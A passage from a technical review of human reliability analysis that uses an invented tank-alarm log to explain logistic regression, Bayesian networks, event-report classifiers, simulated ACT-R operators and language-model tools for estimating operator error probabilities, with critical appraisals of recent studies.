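Not every high-level alarm at the tank is an opportunity for error. If the level hovers around the alarm limit, the alarm may sound ten times in a few minutes, although the operator only has to stop the transfer once. The analyst should count these repeated alarms as one opportunity, and leave out alarms set off by sensor tests.

The analyst then labels each opportunity as on time or late. The limit is 13 minutes at normal flow and 5.5 minutes at twice that flow, so the analyst also needs the flow at that moment, taken from a separate record of plant readings. The records' clocks must agree. If the control log runs two minutes ahead of the alarm journal, a response made after 12 minutes at normal flow will appear to take 14 and be counted as late.

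Some responses leave no trace in the control log, such as when an operator phones a colleague in the plant, who closes a valve by hand. Someone who knows the plant should therefore check apparent errors against the shift notes, preferably without seeing the conditions the model will use as predictors, because a checker who knows the control room was busy may look harder for an excuse.

The predictors must describe conditions before the outcome. For the tank, the analyst might define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in the ten minutes before the high-level alarm.

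### Logistic regression on the tank alarms

Suppose a plant has a log of 20,000 tank alarms with 40 late responses. These numbers are invented:

| | Alarms | Late responses | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During alarm floods | 2,000 | 30 | 0.015 | 30 ÷ 1,970 = 0.0152 |
| At other times | 18,000 | 10 | 0.00056 | 10 ÷ 17,990 = 0.00056 |

Dividing the odds in floods by the odds at other times gives an odds ratio of about 27. Logistic regression expresses the same comparison as an equation for the logarithm of the odds:

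ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*,

where *p* is the probability of a late response and *x* is 1 in a flood and 0 otherwise. The two coefficients are

- *b*₀ = ln(10 ÷ 17,990) = −7.50
- *b*₁ = ln(27.4) = 3.31.

In a flood, the log odds are −7.50 + 3.31 = −4.19, which is a probability of 0.015. With one yes-or-no predictor, the regression only reproduces the rates in the table. It becomes useful when the analyst adds more predictors, such as the time of day and the number of tanks filling at once, because some combinations of conditions will have too few alarms to estimate a rate from those alarms alone.

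The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 13 to 56. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of late responses, so doubling the number of on-time responses would hardly narrow the interval. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per predictor, which would limit this model to about four predictors.

Each additional predictor multiplies the odds of error by its own factor, as in SPAR-H's correction for several adverse conditions. An analyst who thinks two conditions are worse together than their separate effects suggest has to add a term for the combination, and needs enough errors made under both conditions at the same time to estimate it.

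A carelessly defined predictor can change the odds ratio considerably. Suppose the analyst also counts alarms that sound in the ten minutes after the high-level alarm. A neglected tank may set off further alarms, so a late response can create a "flood". If this moves 5 of the 10 late responses at quiet times into the flood group, the odds ratio rises from 27 to 64. The model then appears to predict errors better, but the predictor is now partly a result of those errors.

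### When late responses are deliberate

An operator may leave an alarm for good reason. The tank that supplies the transfer might be nearly empty, for example, so that the flow will stop by itself before anything overflows. Suppose half of the 40 late responses were deliberate and correct. The analyst should relabel these 20 as successes, and the result depends on when they occurred:

| Deliberate responses | Late in floods | Late at other times | Odds ratio |
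|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (0.015) | 10 (0.00056) | 27 |
| 20, spread in proportion | 15 (0.0075) | 5 (0.00028) | 27 |
| 20, all in floods | 10 (0.005) | 10 (0.00056) | 9 |

If they occurred in the same proportion during alarm floods as at other times, both error probabilities halve and the odds ratio stays the same. If they all occurred during floods, when operators are most likely to put one alarm aside for a more urgent one, the apparent effect of floods falls by two-thirds. In that case, a plant that had bought an alarm filter because of the original odds ratio would have overestimated the filter's benefit.

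### Testing on crews the model has not seen

Now suppose that all 40 late responses were real errors, but that one of the plant's five crews made most of them:

| | Alarms in floods | Late | Other alarms | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 400 | 24 (0.06) | 3,600 | 4 (0.0011) |
| The other four crews | 1,600 | 6 (0.0038) | 14,400 | 6 (0.0004) |

The odds ratio for floods is 57 for crew A and 9 for the other crews, so the combined value of 27 describes neither. Fitting the model to a random half of the alarms and testing it on the rest would not reveal this, because crew A appears in both halves. The predicted and actual numbers of late responses in the test half would both be about 20.

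If the analyst instead fits the model to the other four crews and tests it on crew A, the model predicts 3 late responses, but crew A had 28. The analyst should repeat this test with each crew left out in turn. If the model is intended for other plants, the analyst needs to leave out whole plants and test the model on those.

A multilevel model can allow for differences between crews by giving each crew its own baseline and estimating how much the baselines vary, so its prediction for a new crew has a suitably wide range. But five crews are too few to estimate that variation well, however many alarms they have handled. The plant should also find out what is different about crew A. If its operators cover a second unit at night, the crew may need an extra person, and the model needs staffing as a predictor.

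The analyst also has to check calibration by grouping the test alarms by predicted probability and comparing predicted with observed errors in each group. For 5,000 new alarms, of which 500 are in floods, the original model predicts 7.5 late responses in floods and 2.5 at other times. Even if the model is right, the total could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance. A test of this size would therefore reveal an estimate five times too high, but not one 30 percent too high.

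### Regression with very few errors

Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, fitted logistic regressions to errors that Korean operators made in 223 recorded simulator sessions. In simple switch operations, operators omitted 12 of 667 actions, and the log odds of an omission were

−6.701 + 0.175 × number of components to operate.

The probability rises from 0.0015 for one component to 0.007 for ten. An analyst can use this result to decide, for example, whether to split a long procedure step in two.

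Other results from the same data were unusable. Operators made 5 errors in 395 comparisons of plant readings, and the regression estimated that having several faults at once multiplied the odds of error by 1.5 billion. An estimate this large typically arises when every error falls under one condition. The odds of error under the other condition are then zero, so the odds ratio has no finite value and the software stops at some enormous number. Kim and colleagues recognised this and interpreted only the models based on eight or more errors. But they also let the software choose predictors from 27 conditions, and with only eight errors, some conditions could easily look important by chance.

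*Estimating the quantitative relation between PSFs and HEPs from full-scope simulator data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) later applied the method to more than 10,000 data points and derived a multiplier for each condition that proved significant. These multipliers are based on counted errors, unlike most in older HRA methods.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents conditions and outcomes as nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of causes. For the tank, an analyst might draw an arrow from "alarm flood" to "operator overloaded" and another from there to "late response". One way to fill the tables is:

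- The operator is overloaded on 30 percent of occasions in a flood and on 1 percent otherwise.
- An overloaded operator responds late with a probability of 0.05, and any other operator with a probability of 0.00006.

In a flood, the probability of a late response is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.00006 = 0.015. At other times it is 0.00056, so the network reproduces the log exactly. The network can also estimate the probability that a late response occurred in a flood, which is 75 percent if 1 alarm in 10 occurs in one. If the journal for some hours is missing, the network can still give a probability by averaging over the two possibilities, which is partly why Amazu and colleagues chose a Bayesian network.

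The log does not record overload, so doubling both probabilities of overload and halving the probability that an overloaded operator is late would fit the data equally well. A good fit therefore does not show which explanation is right, and the analyst has to choose by judgement or measure overload separately.

Large networks need far more data. A node with six causes, each with three levels, has 3⁶ = 729 rows in its table. Even 26,000 simulator results, about the size of SACADA in 2018, would average 36 per row, and many rows would contain no errors.

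Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, filled three such networks, one each for gathering information, making decisions and carrying out actions, mostly with numbers from SACADA. Levine counted results rated "satisfactory but deficient" as failures, which gave an error rate of about 1.8 percent, compared with the 0.8 percent that Chang and Franklin found for unsatisfactory results alone. SACADA often leaves a condition blank, so Levine had to decide whether a blank meant the condition was normal or irrelevant.

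Where experts had also estimated a probability, Levine treated their estimate as if it came from 120 observations. The combined value for an error is

(120 × expert probability + errors) ÷ (120 + opportunities).

Suppose a new plant has had 50 tank alarms during floods, with no late responses, and its analyst uses the HEART estimate of 0.033 as the expert probability. With a weight of 120, the combined estimate is (4 + 0) ÷ (120 + 50), or about 0.023. It would be 0.006 with a weight of 12 and 0.032 with a weight of 1,200. Levine chose 120 to reflect the experts' long experience, since the source of the estimates gave no weight. The choice hardly matters for the plant with 2,000 alarms during floods, where a weight of 120 gives an estimate of 0.016, close to the observed 0.015.

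Levine filled the remaining gaps with multipliers from IDHEAS and from psychological experiments. In one experiment, people searching for rare targets made 3.65 times as many errors when they relied on biased shortcuts. Where no such evidence existed, Levine took multipliers from SPAR-H and CREAM. The networks combine observed errors with values from older methods, so an analyst would have to trace each table entry to know which kind supports a particular result.

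The product *x* of a probability and its multipliers can also exceed 1, in which case Levine replaces it with 1 − 1 ÷ (*x* + 10). This correction can make the estimate fall as conditions get worse, as can happen in SPAR-H. For example, a product of 0.95 needs no correction, but if another adverse condition doubles it to 1.9, the formula gives 0.92.

Levine checked the information network against the Three Mile Island accident. Entering the conditions of that night raised the probability of watching the wrong data from 0.0022 to 0.021, and that of dismissing correct data from 0.024 to 0.065. Both changes are in the right direction, but a single accident with a known outcome cannot show whether 0.021 is accurate. Levine's comparisons with German plant experience and with crews in an American simulator study are better suited to testing accuracy.

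### What more flexible models add

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums. Both can find thresholds and combinations that nobody specified. For instance, floods might delay operators only when two tanks are filling and the flow is high. A logistic regression would miss this unless the analyst added that combination to the model.

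An analyst needs many recorded errors to find such patterns. If a decision tree divides the 40 late responses among eight groups, each group contains five on average, and one more or one fewer late response changes a group's rate by about a fifth. With this little data, a flexible model is likely to beat the regression only if the pattern is very strong.

Analysts tend to report accuracy, which means little when errors are rare. A model that predicts an on-time response to every tank alarm is right 99.8 percent of the time but never identifies an error. A model that predicts a late response during every alarm flood is right only 90 percent of the time but identifies 30 of the 40 late responses. Analysts should therefore report recall, the share of errors that a model identifies, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. The second model has a recall of 75 percent and a precision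 of 1.5 percent.

To give rare errors more weight in a model, analysts often train it on a balanced sample, such as all 40 late responses and 40 on-time responses chosen at random. The average predicted probability is then 0.5 instead of 0.002. The sample keeps 1 in 499 of the on-time responses, so the analyst has to divide the predicted odds by 499 before using them in a risk model, but the odds ratio needs no correction.

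### Why event reports have no denominator

In December 1994, an operator at an American plant went to open an electrical breaker. The operator found the right one but dropped the tag, and after picking it up pressed the trip button of a different breaker. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* uses the plant's report of this error as an example. Nobody filed reports that year on the breakers that operators opened correctly, so the reports don't show how many times operators did this task.

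Equipment data are better in this respect because, according to Idaho National Laboratory (INL), American plants report how often equipment had to work and how long it ran, as well as its failures. For human errors, the main source is the licensee event report, which a plant must send to the NRC within 60 days of a reportable event. Errors that operators corrected in time are often not reportable, so the count of errors is incomplete too.

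The frequency of a condition in event reports is little evidence of its danger unless the analyst also knows how common the condition is among all alarms. Of the 40 late responses at the tank, 75 percent occurred in floods. Floods account for only 10 percent of alarms, so the odds ratio is 27. If they accounted for 75 percent, floods would make no difference. An analyst who has event reports and a plant log could draw a random sample of normal alarms from the log and compare their conditions with those in the reports. This comparison would give the odds ratio, and the total number of alarms would then give the error probability.

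Most research on event reports concerns the causes of errors rather than their probability. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, classified the errors in 190 American reports. Morais et al. (2021), in *Identification of human errors and influencing factors*, trained a program to find organisational, technological and individual factors in accident reports, because analysts take so long to read them. *Data-theoretic approach for socio-technical risk analysis* used text classifiers on American reports to estimate probabilities for problems in plants' training systems. A classifier can count the reports that mention poor training, but it can't count the shifts on which poorly trained operators made no error.

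Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, show how easily an analyst can overinterpret such data. Two analysts labelled 59 reported events at Chinese plants, with good agreement. The events were real, but all 59 were events serious enough to report:

| | Events | With a procedural problem |
|---|---|---|
| With an interface problem | 22 | 19 (86%) |
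| Without one | 37 | 27 (73%) |

The proportion of reports with a procedural deviation rises from 73 percent without interface problems to 86 percent with them, an increase of less than a fifth. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the odds ratio of 2.35 that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a deviation, but odds ratios approximate ratios of probabilities only for rare outcomes, such as late responses at the tank. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.57 to 9.68, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Confusing displays that misled nobody would not have been reported, which makes interface and procedural problems look more closely linked than they are in daily work.

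A random forest identified procedure-related events with 68 percent accuracy. Labelling every event as procedure-related would have been 78 percent accurate, because 46 of the 59 events were. The year was by far the most important predictor.

Xiao and colleagues also had six graduate students check plant readings on a simulator. The students made 22 errors in 518 checks, so an error rate can be calculated (about 4.2%). However, all five scenarios contained traps, such as nearly identical parameter names, and the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the traps caused.

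### The NRC's classifier of human-performance events

Homiack's program identifies licensee event reports that involve human performance, so that NRC staff have fewer reports to read. It was trained on 14,533 reports from 1993 to 2017, about 32 percent of which involved human factors, with labels from the agency's Human Factors Information System. The NRC's *Coding Scheme for Human Factors* has eight categories, including training, communication, oversight and fitness for duty. The agency updated the scheme in 2006, so a label may have a slightly different meaning in earlier and later reports.

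The program uses naive Bayes, which starts from the overall odds and multiplies them by a factor for each word:

odds = 0.32 ÷ 0.68 × factor for word 1 × factor for word 2 × …

A word's factor is its frequency in reports with human factors divided by its frequency in other reports. Words such as "crew", "briefing" and "knowledge" raise the odds that a report involves human factors, while "corrosion", "capacitor" and "lightning" lower them. Illustrative factors of 4 for "crew" and 3 for "briefing" together multiply the odds by 12, to 5.6, which is a probability of 0.85. The method is naive because it treats words as independent. Crews hold briefings, so the two words often occur together, and multiplying by both factors counts much of the same evidence twice.

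Homiack illustrates the program's use with an average year of 137 reports:

| | Program selects the report | Program rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors present | 43 | 2 |
| No human factors | 71 | 21 |

Staff would read the 114 selected reports and skip the other 23, saving 17 percent of the work. Recall is 96 percent and precision 38 percent. The program classifies only 64 of the 137 reports correctly (47 percent), whereas rejecting every report would be 67 percent accurate but find no relevant ones. Low accuracy is acceptable here because missing a relevant report is worse for the NRC than reading an irrelevant one. The saving is modest, and the program does not estimate the probability of operator error, but it could help build a larger collection of human errors for analysts to study.

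### What recent models were trained to predict

The label determines what a model can estimate. Amazu and colleagues used logistic regression to select predictors from their simulated chemical plant, then built a Bayesian network from those predictors. Their data included actual outcomes, ranging from a safe plant to an imploded tank, although most came from students. At least one of their measures would not work as a label for an error probability. It rates performance as "optimal" for the fastest quarter of participants, "good" for the next quarter and "poor" for everyone else, so half of the participants would be rated poor even if all of them had saved the plant.

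Some of the candidate predictors, such as response time, are known too late to be used for a warning. A fair test would also have to keep all of a participant's scenarios together, for the same reason that a test on tank alarms should keep crews together.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) started from 212 Chinese event reports but did not predict the errors in them. Five experts rated 11 performance shaping factors in each report from 1 to 5, with 0 for any factor the report did not mention. If those zeros stayed in the calculations, the correlation of 0.46 between stress and task complexity may partly reflect which factors report writers tend to mention together. Experts' comparisons of the factors then supplied the probabilities for a Bayesian network of situation awareness.

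Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network on data from 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who responded to a simulated steam generator tube rupture. The network predicted the participants' questionnaire ratings of their own awareness with an average error of 14.3 percent. But an operator who has misdiagnosed the accident may still report excellent awareness. The error is also hard to judge without knowing how well the same prediction for everyone would do. If half of the operators rated an item 5 and the other half 6, predicting 5.5 for everyone would give an average error of only 9 percent.

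The participants worked in teams of two or three, but Chen and colleagues tested the network by leaving out one sample at a time. The training data could therefore include samples from a participant's teammates, who had faced the same events. Leaving out whole teams would have been a harder and more informative test.

The labels are least informative when they come from an older HRA method. Suppose an analyst generates 10,000 combinations of SPAR-H ratings, calculates the error probability for each and trains a neural network on the results. The network could match SPAR-H's values for new combinations almost perfectly, because they all follow the same formula. But if SPAR-H's multiplier for poor procedures is five times too high, the network's estimates will be too high as well, and testing them against other SPAR-H values can't reveal the error.

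## Estimating error with simulated operators and language models

A neural network trained on SPAR-H values repeats SPAR-H's errors, and researchers face a similar risk when they replace human operators with simulated ones. They use simulated operators because new reactor designs, such as China's high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay, have little operating history and few trained crews. In the simulated control room for a six-reactor version of this design, each reactor operator looks after two reactors, so error rates from crews who run one large reactor may not apply.

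### A simulated operator in ACT-R

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a computer model of human thinking that psychologists use to predict how long tasks take and when memory fails. It stores skills as if-then rules and facts in units called chunks. To model an operator, an analyst breaks a procedure into small acts, such as hearing an order, finding a reading and pressing a button, and writes rules for each.

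Suppose the simulated operator has to compare the water level in a steam generator with the 12 percent limit for starting feed and bleed. One rule moves attention to the gauge, another reads the value and a third requests the limit from memory. By default, each rule takes 0.05 seconds and each shift of attention 0.085 seconds. The time needed to recall the limit depends on the chunk's activation, *A*, which is higher for facts that the operator has used often or recently:

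recall time = *F* × e^(−*A*).

*ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) sets *F* at 1.15 seconds. Recall then takes 0.42 seconds at an activation of 1 and 1.15 seconds at an activation of 0. ACT-R adds random noise to the activation, so the time varies from run to run. If the activation falls below a threshold, τ, recall fails and the operator may omit a step. The model can also retrieve a similar but wrong chunk, such as the limit for another reading, which can lead to an error of commission.

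The probability that recall fails is

1 ÷ [1 + e^((*A* − τ) ÷ *s*)],

where *s* is the amount of noise. With an activation of 1 and the threshold of −0.5 that Balaji and colleagues used, the probability is 0.0025 if *s* is 0.25 and 0.047 if *s* is 0.5. Doubling the noise therefore makes the error 19 times as likely, although the median recall time stays the same. An analyst who checks only typical times against human data could miss a large mistake in the error rate.

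### From simulated times to an error probability

*A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used ACT-R to estimate one part of IDHEAS-ECA, the probability that the operator runs out of time. The human data came from three graduate students, who completed 22 trials on a full-size simulator of the gas-cooled reactor's control room. The students made few errors, so the researchers could check only the model's timing.

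They then generated 40 ACT-R runs of three short procedures and used them to train TimeGAN, a pair of competing neural networks. One produces artificial time series, and the other is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The table compares the students' times, from five trials, with the simulated times, in seconds, as mean ± standard deviation.

| Procedure | Students | ACT-R | TimeGAN |
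|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.37 ± 1.22 | 5.48 ± 0.12 | 5.48 ± 0.02 |
| Second | 5.77 ± 1.23 | 5.49 ± 0.11 | 5.49 ± 0.02 |
| Third | 17.35 ± 1.53 | 17.39 ± 0.21 | 17.36 ± 0.06 |

The average times agree well, but ACT-R's times vary much less than the students', and TimeGAN's vary less still. Xiao and colleagues compared TimeGAN's output with ACT-R's, not with people's times, so their check could not reveal the missing variation. If an operator had 20 seconds for the third procedure, a normal distribution fitted to the students' times would give a 4 percent chance of being late, while the TimeGAN distribution would give practically zero.

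The time available in the framework also varies. For the third procedure it has a median of about 20 seconds and a spread of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. With a required time of 17.36 seconds, the probability of running out of time is

Φ[(ln 17.36 − 2.99) ÷ 0.15] = 0.18,

far above the 0.0005 that Xiao and colleagues report. They also give two totals for this procedure, 0.0087 in one place and 0.0039 in another.

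The estimate for the first procedure totals 0.0087, of which 0.0082 comes from ordinary IDHEAS-ECA worksheets. The cognitive simulation and the synthetic data contribute only the remaining 0.0005, or about 6 percent.

### A process operator that learns

Balaji and colleagues modelled an operator at a simulated ethanol plant with 48 rules. When an alarm sounds, the model finds the disturbed variable, opens its trend graph, tries a valve and checks the result. It is rewarded for correct actions and penalised for wrong ones, and it stores which valve worked. Two further settings control how far it moves a valve at each step and how far inside the normal range it brings a reading before stopping. It can handle only one disturbance at a time.

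The model failed in 76 of 426 trials, or 18 percent. This rate is not an estimate of how often people fail, because the trials include early attempts when the model was still learning, whereas the human participants had instructions that named the correct control action.

The researchers compared the model's gaze with that of people who completed 110 similar tasks. Both moved their attention between the trend graph and the correct valve control more often while acting than while diagnosing. The model also showed this pattern when it failed, though with fewer such movements. The comparison therefore supports the model's account of where operators look, but provides little evidence of how often they fail.

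### Running a crew and a plant together

In dynamic HRA, a simulated crew and a plant model run together. The plant model calculates pressures and water levels, the simulated crew reacts, and its actions change the state of the simulated plant. Analysts repeat the run many times with different response times and equipment faults.

In HUNTER (Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability), the analyst enters the procedure and the performance shaping factors, and the program assigns a time distribution and a basic error probability to each step. If a step takes longer than the plant allows, the simulated operator moves to the procedure's alternative instruction. The IDAC model represents a whole crew, including its communication and stress. Validation studies suggest that IDAC needs adjusting for particular groups, such as novices.

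A fixed event tree has a branch for whether the crew restored feedwater and, if not, another for whether it started feed and bleed. A simulation can show how the first task interferes with the second. Suppose the core is damaged 45 minutes after feedwater is lost, and feed and bleed takes the crew 10 minutes. The crew will not begin it until it gives up on repairing a pump. Every crew that keeps working on the pump past minute 35 fails, even if it makes no mistake in any procedure step. If repair attempts last that long in 1 in 10 simulated runs, the failure probability is at least 0.1.

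The plant's behavior can also change how much time the crew has to act. A pump that delivers a little water might delay the cue for feed and bleed from minute 15 to minute 25, but delay core damage only from minute 45 to minute 50. The crew would then have 25 minutes after the cue instead of 30. An analyst could add a branch to the event tree for this case, but would have to anticipate it, and would need more branches for other flows and starting times.

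The resulting probability still depends on what the analyst assumes about the crew. In this example, the assumption that crews will not abandon the pump matters more than the precision of the plant model.

### Language models that assist analysts

Several recent tools use language models for the slower parts of an analysis. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University developed KRAIL, which looks up basic error probabilities in the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA tables. A language model describes the task, its context, the mental activities involved and the time limits as four separate jobs. The model then proposes the table categories that fit, an expert accepts or corrects them, and a database search returns the error rate.

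Language models and experts prepared the test's 96 cases from the sources behind the same tables. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's first five suggestions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model identified the right performance shaping factor in 72 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the type of factor. It took about 100 seconds per case, significantly less than a doctoral student needed.

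Scoring the first five suggestions makes sense if an expert will choose among them, but a wrong choice can greatly change the estimate. In the tables, the probability of dismissing critical data in an emergency is 0.0016 if the operator has no misleading expectation and 0.25 otherwise, more than 150 times as high. Both values are also expert judgements rather than measurements, however quickly they are found. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a current one would probably choose categories more accurately.

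A second Tsinghua tool searches for parts of an interface where errors are likely. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) recorded six graduate students' clicks and mapped each procedure step to a route through the screens. They flagged routes on which students made errors or took unusually long. They also used a language-processing model to compare the names on each screen, because an operator may confuse "Main Pump Start" with "Main Pump Shutdown".

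Students made errors on 12 routes, 7 of which had relatively long completion times. These flagged routes only partly matched those that experts would have chosen, and some of the others looked easy. The tool is therefore useful for finding places that experts overlook, but one student's slip may be chance, and the researchers did not test whether new operators made more errors on the flagged routes. They also trained a classifier to rate interfaces from how crowded the screen was, how similar the names were and how far the cursor had to travel. Its average accuracy was 87.5 percent, but this was measured against experts' ratings.

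### Supporting a crew in real time

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tools to advise operators while they work. It uses a language model to write the ACT-R code, which removes much of the manual work. The system predicts how long the next steps will take, and KRAIL estimates the probability of a mistake. If the combined risk is too high, the system can only make a suggestion, which a human must approve.

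The system takes only the median time from ACT-R and uses the NRC's recommended spread of 0.28 on a logarithmic scale, which is more cautious than ACT-R's own narrow spread. The test involved three graduate students according to the description of the experiment, but six according to the discussion. Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times matched the students' recorded times, but they did not compare errors with and without the system. KRAIL's speed is also a difficulty, because it can take up to 150 seconds, almost half of the 5.5 minutes that the tank operator has at the higher flow.

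*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a simpler advisory system. A language model received live temperatures, pressures and flows from an experimental rig and recommended moving a control rod in steps of 5 percent, with 30-second pauses. It also flagged false readings that the researchers had inserted, such as negative flows. These results show that the model could interpret the data, but they do not show that operators would make fewer errors with its advice.

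### Generating workload scores and crew behaviour

*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes WELLA, a language model trained to answer workload questionnaires as an operator would. It was trained on operators' answers after simulated startups, shutdowns and accidents. WELLA accounted for 90 to 96 percent of the variation in the three reactor operators' scores, but only 38 percent for the shift supervisor. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the operators' answers, did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. The comparison therefore mainly shows how valuable those answers were. WELLA's output is a workload score, which an analyst would still have to convert into an error probability.

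In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced a whole crew with three copies of a language model, which played operators at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl and read each other's messages as the accident unfolded. Across 50 runs, another copy of the model scored the conversations for delay, incorrect procedure use and suppressed disagreement. In the Three Mile Island runs that met all the historical criteria, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach a correct diagnosis or recovery action, close to the historical 138.

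However, a hidden moderator had steered the agents towards the historical errors by sending private corrections when an agent recovered too early, challenged a superior too strongly or reasoned better than the real operators had. Without the moderator, agents in pilot runs found the correct diagnosis much earlier. The 138-minute delay was therefore partly built into the simulation, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the model can predict delays. The agents also had the real operators' names, and the language model had very probably learned about both accidents from its training text.

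A fair test would use an accident absent from the model's training data and a moderator with no information about the outcome. More capable language models might not perform better, because they might diagnose the fault even sooner and behave less like a confused crew.

### How much evidence generated data contain

For the operators who missed 3 of 600 tank alarms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error probability ran from about 0.001 to 0.015. Suppose an analyst builds a simulated operator with those operators' estimated error probability of 0.005 and runs it through a million alarms. The interval from those runs is about 0.0049 to 0.0051, but it applies only to the simulated operator and doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the real operators.

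Information theory states the limit generally. If the generated data, *S*, depend on the true error rate, θ, only through the human data and assumptions, *D*, then

*I*(θ; *S*) ≤ *I*(θ; *D*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Generating more data cannot remove this limit.

*D* includes more than a few students' trials. ACT-R draws on decades of memory and attention experiments, and a language model draws on a vast amount of human writing. This is a good reason to expect a simulation to do better than the local data alone. But those experiments rarely involved trained operators in an emergency, so researchers still need to check the results against such operators. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that combining cognitive models with AI requires richer data and rigorous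 validation.

Simulation can also reveal consequences that nobody had worked out from the existing evidence. For example, the conflict between repairing a pump and starting feed and bleed follows from the plant's physics and the order of the tasks. In the *NuHF-Claw* experiment, one navigation sequence required 11 consecutive interactions, and a designer could shorten it without knowing the exact error probability.

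Ranking designs also needs less accuracy than estimating a probability. If a model predicts 12 seconds for one screen layout and 20 for another, and is 30 percent too fast for both, the order is still right. The order could be wrong if the layout predicted to be faster puts two similarly named valves side by side and the model does not represent confusion between names. Researchers can check the predicted times with few trials. If times varied as much as the students' did on the third procedure, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, five trials per layout would be enough to detect an 8-second difference. Showing that an error probability is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

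## Deciding whether fitted probabilities should replace judged ones

In the invented log of 20,000 tank alarms, operators responded late to 40, so the fitted probability of a late response is 0.002. The HEART estimate for the same alarm was 0.033, more than 16 times as high. Whether the plant should switch to the fitted value depends on how closely the logged alarms match the failure in its risk model, and many other failures have no closely matching log.

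### The case for replacement

Analysts who judge the same failure often give it different probabilities. In the European benchmark exercise of the 1980s, considerable differences remained even after the organisers had supplied everything except the probabilities. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) still named inconsistency among practitioners as a frequent criticism of HRA. Two people who count late responses in the same log, using the same definition, should get the same answer.

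Many judged values also come from tables for equipment that plants are replacing. THERP covers analogue meters and paper procedures, and Andreas Bye points out in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned* (2018) that much of THERP's data came from outside the nuclear industry. A plant with a digital control room can count mistaken clicks instead of judging whether such values suit a screen.

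Plants can also check and correct a count. If an auditor finds that 20 of the 40 late responses were deliberate and correct, the plant relabels them and the estimate falls to 0.001. An auditor who doubts an expert's estimate of 0.01 can ask for the reasons or consult another expert, but has no list of cases to inspect.

Defenders of judgement reply that counting only moves the disagreement to an earlier step. For example, the three analyses of SACADA data on feed and bleed gave probabilities from 0.019 to 0.061. But a reviewer can trace this spread to the analysts' choices of tasks and conditions, and rerun the calculation with different choices.

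### The case against

Logs contain few of the operator failures that matter most in a risk model, such as those after a total loss of feedwater. Supporters of fitted values answer that the experts have not seen these accidents either. Both methods have to extrapolate, but fitting at least starts from measured error rates for the individual steps.

Logs also omit what operators intended and believed. Researchers at Halden had video, interviews and simulator logs for each crew, and still found it hard to say which factor had caused a failure. A poor procedure might have contributed, for example, but a better-trained crew could have coped with it. A plant log holds much less information. The reason for a late response often makes no difference to an overflow probability, since the tank overflows whether the operator was distracted or mistaken. The reason does matter when the late response was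 deliberate and correct, and when the plant wants to know what to improve.

Bye also warns that correlations can mislead, because so many conditions in a control room vary together. The Halden researchers deliberately varied only the complexity of the task, so that was the only condition whose effect they could establish by experiment. How much this matters depends on how the number is used. A risk model of the plant as it stands needs only the frequency of late responses, and a correlation with alarm floods can improve that prediction whatever its cause. But the cause matters when a plant's managers are deciding whether to buy an alarm filter to reduce delays. If short-staffed night shifts cause both the floods and the delays, the filter will achieve little.

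Finally, the task itself changes. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the company launched an AI assistant for commercial nuclear plants in August 2026. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all 94 American reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and most had accepted. If operators start to consult such an assistant when an alarm sounds, error rates from before its arrival will describe a different task.

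Automation can change the job even more. Bye (2024), in *Human Success*, expects operators to spend more of their time monitoring both the plant and the automation for faults. If a system carries out the procedure, an operator has no steps to omit, and thousands of recorded omissions reveal little about whether someone will notice that the automation is acting on a faulty sensor. Judged probabilities go out of date too, and a log will at least show that the error rate has changed. But the log has no data on the new job at first, so the plant has to rely on judgement again for a while.

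### Does data always need a method?

In 2006, Bye and colleagues at Halden concluded that estimating error probabilities directly from simulator runs, without an HRA method, would take "an enormous number of scenarios". In 2018, Bye judged that larger databases had not changed that conclusion.

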